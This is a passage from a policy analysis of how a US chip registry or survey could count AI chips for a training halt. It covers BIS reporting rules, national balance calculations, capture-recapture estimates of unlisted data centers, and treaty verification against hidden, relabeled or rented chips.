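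Companies would object that the reports reveal trade secrets. A rival that knew how many chips a developer had, and how many it planned to add in the next six months, could make a good guess at when the developer's next model would be ready. In its 2024 proposal, BIS called the information companies would report "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Section 705's confidentiality rule addresses part of this objection. A registry could also leave out rental prices and customers' names, which aren't needed for a halt census.

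A legal ban on disclosure doesn't stop hackers, and a complete registry would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur. Epoch AI has already published the locations of the largest sites, but the registry would add exact chip counts, smaller sites and storage locations that outsiders can't see. BIS could reduce the damage from a theft by keeping only totals for each site and leaving the serial-number lists with the companies, where inspectors could examine them. But BIS could then no longer match serial numbers across companies on its own computers, and it would depend on each company to preserve an honest list.

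The objection about government overreach is harder to answer, because it is partly a disagreement about what the registry is for. Convergence Analysis argued that registration alone wouldn't restrict anyone or slow innovation, but acknowledged that it would make later limits on computing power easier to impose. People who want the option of a halt see that as the main benefit, while it gives people who distrust such limits a good reason to oppose the registry from the start. Companies may also sue, as cryptocurrency miners did over the EIA's emergency survey. A law from Congress would be a firmer basis for the registry than an executive order, which the next president can revoke, as happened in 2025.

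Convergence Analysis also expected allies to object to American surveillance if the United States required reports on chip transfers between foreign companies. A registry limited to chips in the United States would largely avoid that problem.

### A single survey or a standing registry

What happened in 2023 and 2024 gives a rough idea of how fast each approach could be. BIS sent its first survey 88 days after President Biden signed the executive order, but took more than ten months to propose the permanent rule. The rule was still unfinished when the order was revoked more than four months after the proposal.

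| | One-time survey | Standing registry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Questionnaires within about three months, perhaps sooner in an emergency | Probably more than a year |
| Completeness | Existing chips, if BIS knows whom to ask | New sales and transfers, plus existing chips if owners must register them |
| Ease of evasion | Easier, since companies answer once | Harder, since sellers and buyers keep filing reports that should match |

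A survey's main weakness is that it goes out of date quickly. If the United States still receives 78% of new compute, it is adding about 7 million H100e a quarter. A perfect count of its 30 million H100e would miss almost a fifth of the stock after three months. This would matter less if a halt also froze deliveries, but BIS would still have to track chips that changed hands.

BIS also has to know whom to survey. In January 2024 it surveyed companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models, which would be a poor way to find a leasing company or a small neocloud. BIS could instead ask Nvidia, Broadcom and the large server makers who their customers are, then survey those customers and anyone they had sold to. Each round would add weeks, but BIS would find owners it hadn't known about.

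A registry that recorded only new sales would omit the chips already in the country. At 7 million H100e a quarter, it would take more than a year to record as much computing power as those chips provide. The quickest way to build a complete registry would therefore be to survey existing chips first, then require companies to report changes.

Evasion would be easiest for companies that BIS has no other record of. A known buyer that left 10,000 chips out of its answer would risk being contradicted by the seller's records, but a company that had bought used racks from several small resellers might not appear in anyone's answers. A maximum fine of $10,000 wouldn't deter an owner with $100 million of hidden hardware. A registry would make evasion harder over time because the buyer and seller would both have to report each resale, though it wouldn't help with chips that had disappeared before it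 started.

A registry under section 705 would also stop working whenever the DPA lapsed. One of the quarterly reports in BIS's 2024 proposal was due every October 15. If the rule had been in force in 2025, that deadline would have fallen during the lapse, and companies could have argued that they no longer had to file.

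## How the records could be combined into a count for a halt

A government could count the country's AI chips in two ways. Sales, customs and export records give a national total, while owners' reports and site records show how many chips are at each address. Inspectors would then have to find the chips that are in the national total but not recorded at any address. The government could probably locate most of the largest American sites this way within weeks, but a national total that was only 5% too low could omit more computing power than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

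### What proposed halts would require

How complete a count has to be depends on what the halt prohibits. One of the strictest proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a hundredth of the size at which BIS's 2024 proposal would have required a report.

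The chip rules would apply to any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, work on the same job or have fast enough links between them, so boxed chips in a storeroom could count. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building or a single 72-chip rack would be over the limit. BIS's 2024 threshold for a reportable cluster was more than 3,000 times higher.

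Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into monitored sites and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types and numbers, the networking between chips, and serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Most computing power wouldn't have to move. Sites with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to send their chips to a larger monitored site, but they would still own them and could use them remotely.

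*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier survey of verification methods, proposes a simpler record, a chip registry. Data center operators would list the chips they own and where those chips are, and update the entry after each sale. Inspectors would visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. The survey rates such a registry as highly feasible and possible in under a year.

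Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and few of them contain AI chips. Companies may also learn to train one model across many modest sites, none of which would stand out. AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so new ones are fairly easy to follow. But following new chips does little to locate the millions that companies already have.

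### The national balance

The total for a given date can start from an earlier total and account for everything that changed:

Domestic stock = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − retirements − undelivered inventory

The opening stock includes every AI chip in the country at the start, whether or not a customer has received it. The last term removes chips that sellers in the United States still hold at the end. Chips in Nvidia's Asian warehouses don't belong in that term, because nobody has imported them yet. Domestic production covers only chips that companies also package in the United States, since those packaged abroad come back as imports.

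| Term | Record that supplies it | Usual error | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Owners' survey answers or past sales | Omits older chips and small designers | Too low |
| Imports | Customs entries and invoices | Omits chips under unexpected codes, or counts returning chips twice | Either |
| Domestic production | Packaging plants' shipping records | Omits a new plant | Too low, but only slightly for now |
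| Exports | Export declarations | Omits smuggled chips | Too high |
| Retirements | Proof of destruction | Omits chips scrapped without paperwork | Too high |
| Undelivered inventory | Sellers' and server makers' warehouse records | Omits chips between two companies | Too high |

The opening stock is least complete for old chips, because Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. The missing years add little computing power, because sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI already makes a correction similar to the one needed for undelivered inventory. When it estimates production from sales, it adjusts for manufacturing delays, growing inventories and chips that export controls left unsold.

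If customs officials avoid double-counting, the remaining errors probably make today's total too high. Companies document purchases carefully because they have to pay for them, but nobody has to report scrapping a chip and smugglers don't report their exports, so those chips stay in the count.

A halt would give owners who wanted to keep training a reason to report chips as exported or destroyed while still running them, which would make the total too low. The draft treaty guards against this by treating a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The receiving country would also have to help confirm exports.

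### A worked reconciliation

Companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If 72% of them were in the United States, the domestic stock was about 14.4 million, and a 5% error would be 720,000. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100e at the time. A total that was 5% too low could therefore leave out a frontier developer's entire supply of computing power.

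The same amount of compute would also be far more than enough to break the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at half their peak 8-bit rate, as Scher and colleagues assume, 720,000 H100e working together would reach that limit in about 23 minutes.

An error of only 5% would be a good result. If the American share of these older chips was 68%, as the more recent import figures imply, the stock was 13.6 million, a difference of 800,000. The total depends even more on which chips are included. Leaving out those that weren't running yet would cut it to about 11.5 million.

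Carrying the total forward introduces new errors. Companies sold an estimated 22 million H100e worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026. If 78% went to the United States throughout, the domestic stock rose by 17.2 million, from 14.4 million to 31.6 million. But taking 72% of the September world total of 42 million gives 30.2 million. The difference of 1.4 million H100e is more than the computing power of Stargate Abilene. Much of it probably comes from the opening figure, since starting from 13.6 million would give 30.8 million.

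Suppose the opening stock and the additions were each off by 5%, or 0.72 million and 0.86 million H100e. If both errors went in the same direction, the new total would be off by about 1.6 million. If they were independent, the typical combined error would be smaller:

√(0.72² + 0.86²) ≈ 1.1 million H100e

A government could detect much smaller gaps by calculating a separate balance for each owner. Investigators would add up the chips a company had bought, subtract those it had resold or destroyed, and compare the result with the company's own register. For a company with 615,000 H100e, a 5% error is about 31,000 H100e. The national total would mainly help to check whether any owners were missing from the list.

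The next step is to match the total to addresses. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI's site list had 5.2 million H100e. By late November it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest averaged about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, which would give all 99 about 17 million. If nine-tenths of that was in the United States, the comparison looks like this, with two or three months allowed for installing the chips:

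| H100e | Chips sold by end of 2025 | Chips sold by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic stock | 14.4 million | 30.2 million |
| At listed American sites | At most 5.2 million | About 15.5 million |
| Without an address | At least 9.2 million | About 14.7 million |

The share of compute without an address fell from nearly two-thirds to about half, but the amount grew by more than 5 million H100e. Both figures are rough. Given Epoch AI's 90% interval for how much of the world's compute its list covers, the amount without an address in September could be anywhere from less than half a million to about 19 million H100e.

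Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hasn't listed. Epoch AI estimated that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of world compute at the end of 2025. If they still own that share and keep 15% of it abroad, as in the earlier illustration, they had about 25 million H100e in the United States by September 2026. Even if they owned every listed American site, almost 10 million of those H100e would be at unlisted sites. BIS could therefore find addresses for about two-thirds of the missing compute by questioning these five companies.

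The remaining 5 million would take more work because they are spread across neoclouds, leasing companies, AI developers, universities and other owners. Epoch AI warns that satellite images may not show who owns or uses the chips at a site, so investigators could find a building without knowing whose balance its chips belong to.

### Estimating the sites on neither list

With two separate lists of sites, it is possible to estimate how many sites both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For data centers, one list could come from satellite images and permits, and the other from server makers' delivery addresses. The formula is:

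N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sites on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated number of all sites. Suppose the satellite list has 90 sites, the delivery list has 200, and 60 are on both. The delivery list includes two-thirds of the sites on the satellite list, so it probably includes about two-thirds of all sites. The estimate is 90 × 200 / 60 = 300. The two lists together have 230 different sites, which leaves about 70 to find.

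This works only if being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Large data centers break that assumption, because they are easier to see from space and also receive more deliveries. In the next example, also invented, there are really 100 large sites and 300 small ones:

| Sites | True number | Satellite list | Delivery list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
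| Large | 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 | 100 |
| Small | 300 | 30 | 90 | 9 | 300 |
| All, calculated together | 400 | 110 | 180 | 81 | 244 |

The two lists contain 209 different sites between them. Combining them gives an estimate of 244 sites in total, but there are 400. The estimate is too low because large sites make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists seem more complete than they are. An analyst would expect 35 sites to be missing from the lists, when 191 are missing, nearly all of them small.

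Estimating large and small sites separately gives the right answer here, but the result for small sites depends on only nine matches. If there had happened to be six, the estimate would be 450 small sites, and with 12 it would be 225.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. A satellite analyst might list a campus as one site while a server maker lists each building separately, or ships the racks to a warehouse in another town. If the analyst recognized only 54 of the 81 matches, the combined estimate would rise from 244 to 367, which is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel out.

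Matching is also a problem in estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI has separate evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and of chips on sale in China, and thinks some chips probably appear in both. News reports rarely give serial numbers, so researchers can't measure the overlap or use the formula with confidence.

The method can't estimate the number of sites deliberately kept off both lists. If a company bought used chips through shell companies and stored them in an ordinary warehouse, neither satellite images nor delivery records would reveal them. The two-list estimate is best for judging how many ordinary sites remain to be found.

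### The largest sites or nearly every chip

Finding the largest sites is a fairly small job. The country has 30.2 million H100e, so at most about 300 sites can have 100,000 or more, and at most about 3,000 can have 10,000 or more. The real numbers must be lower, since the five largest sites have 4.9 million between them. Epoch AI's list of 99 sites is a useful start. Of those, 37 are in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be able to locate large data centers in days or weeks.

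There could be far more small clusters. If 1% of the American stock were in clusters averaging 50 H100e, there would be about 6,000 of them. Together they would have about as much computing power as Colossus 1.

The draft treaty's timetable starts with the largest clusters. The table below shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach two training limits, if they ran at half their peak 8-bit rate:

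| Cluster, H100e | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Target date | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellite images |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellite images |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, interviews |
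| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, buyback programs, sting operations |

The Day 1 target depends on governments tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect this, but the United States doesn't appear to be doing it. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives countries 120 days to find and move every cluster above 16 H100e. The slower schedule is more believable, since Scher and colleagues say clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

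They also calculate that most chips would be monitored long before most clusters were. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are enormous and most are small, and they fit it to the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That dataset leaves out most clusters, so the general pattern is more reliable than the predicted number of small ones.

How complete the count must be depends on the training limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a government could ignore clusters below 1,000 H100e for about three years, as long as their owners didn't combine them. If it is 10²⁴, a single cluster of that size would exceed it in under two weeks. A quick halt on frontier training could therefore start with the largest sites, but enforcing the draft treaty's stricter limit requires a nearly full count.

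Connecting several sites weakens this distinction. Ten sites with 5,000 H100e each could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days if they worked together as efficiently as one cluster. If the distance between them halved their efficiency, they would need about 47 days. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

Better algorithms would also make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, when their timetable reaches the smallest clusters, 16 H100e could do what 144 could do at the start. Their treaty would restrict AI research partly to prevent this. Without such restrictions, a count would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters to remain as useful.

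Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total. A census that found 99% of the American stock would still miss about 300,000 H100e. Those chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about four days if they were in one hidden building, but they would be hard to use for a large training run if they were scattered across 6,000 small offices and laboratories.

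### What a foreign government could check

China would have little reason to accept an American declaration on trust. Scher and colleagues write that "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips," and that the United States will assume the same of China. The confidentiality rules for BIS's surveys add a legal obstacle.

Some of the best evidence is outside American control. Chip and memory suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea have records that could show how many chips the United States should have. But Chinese investigators would need access to those records, and public trade statistics are less precise. Taiwanese and American trade figures differ by 3.5%, which would equal about 500,000 H100e if it applied to the whole stock at the end of 2025.

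Inspectors could test the declaration by sampling, but the choice of list is critical. If they picked chips from the American register and checked that each was there, they would learn nothing about undeclared chips. They should instead pick serial numbers from suppliers' sales records and ask to see those chips. If the United States had hidden 2% of the chips sold, a random sample of 150 would include at least one hidden chip 95% of the time:

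1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A missing chip could have broken or been resold, so it would not prove cheating by itself. But if owners needed a certificate to destroy a chip and approval to move one, they would have to produce the paperwork for any missing chip. Checking chips against the suppliers' list would fail if the list was incomplete, or if someone had put the right serial number on the wrong chip.

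The draft treaty allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If there were 10 secret sites among 500 suspicious buildings, 20 random inspections would find at least one only about a third of the time, so inspectors would need good leads.

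The approval rule is an even bigger weakness. Challenge inspections would require consensus on the treaty's executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American building. A refusal would look suspicious, but China wouldn't learn from it what was inside.

Hidden stocks, relabeled chips and rented capacity would each get past these checks in a different way:

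| Check | Hidden stocks | Relabeled chips | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Stored chips use no power | Images don't show chip models | Images don't show who is using the chips |
| Sales and trade records | Chips from unrecorded sales are missing | The records stay correct after someone swaps a chip | The records list the buyer, not the user |
| Samples from the American register | Undeclared chips aren't in the sample | A copied serial number can pass | The chip is present whoever rents it |
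| Challenge inspections | Inspectors may choose the wrong building | A quick look may not reveal a replica | The user can move the work to another site |

Whistleblowers may be more useful than satellite images for finding hidden stocks. Running a secret site takes technicians, suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom could report it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international checks on clusters of every covered size, while satellite images are of little use below about 1,000 H100e. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Secret military sites would be the hardest case, since foreign inspectors would probably get less access to them.

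Relabeling could also hide a chip's computing power. If an owner declared 100,000 B200s as H100s, the register would show the right number of chips but understate their computing power by about 150,000 H100e. Measuring the speed of a sample of the chips would expose this, but it would take longer than reading labels, and owners might object that it interrupted their customers' work.

Chips that report their own location could be harder to move in secret. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* describes growing interest in location tracking among US policymakers and cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. One method sends a signal to the chip from several servers and measures how quickly it replies, which doesn't work if the chip is switched off. Scher and Thiergart also warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could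 make another device answer in its place. They expected methods secure against a government to take at least two years.

A developer could get around a halt by renting chips, without anyone hiding them. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. An accurate register would list SpaceXAI as the owner even if Anthropic did all the training there. If inspectors monitored only the sites that a developer owned or had used before, the developer could move its work to another company's data center. The draft treaty avoids this by requiring monitoring of what the chips do at every declared site, whoever the customer is.

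An American developer could also rent chips in another country, such as Malaysia. The United States could correctly declare every chip on its own territory and still leave those chips out. They would belong in Malaysia's declaration if it had joined the treaty. If it hadn't, Chinese inspectors could count every chip in the United States and still miss a training run in Malaysia.
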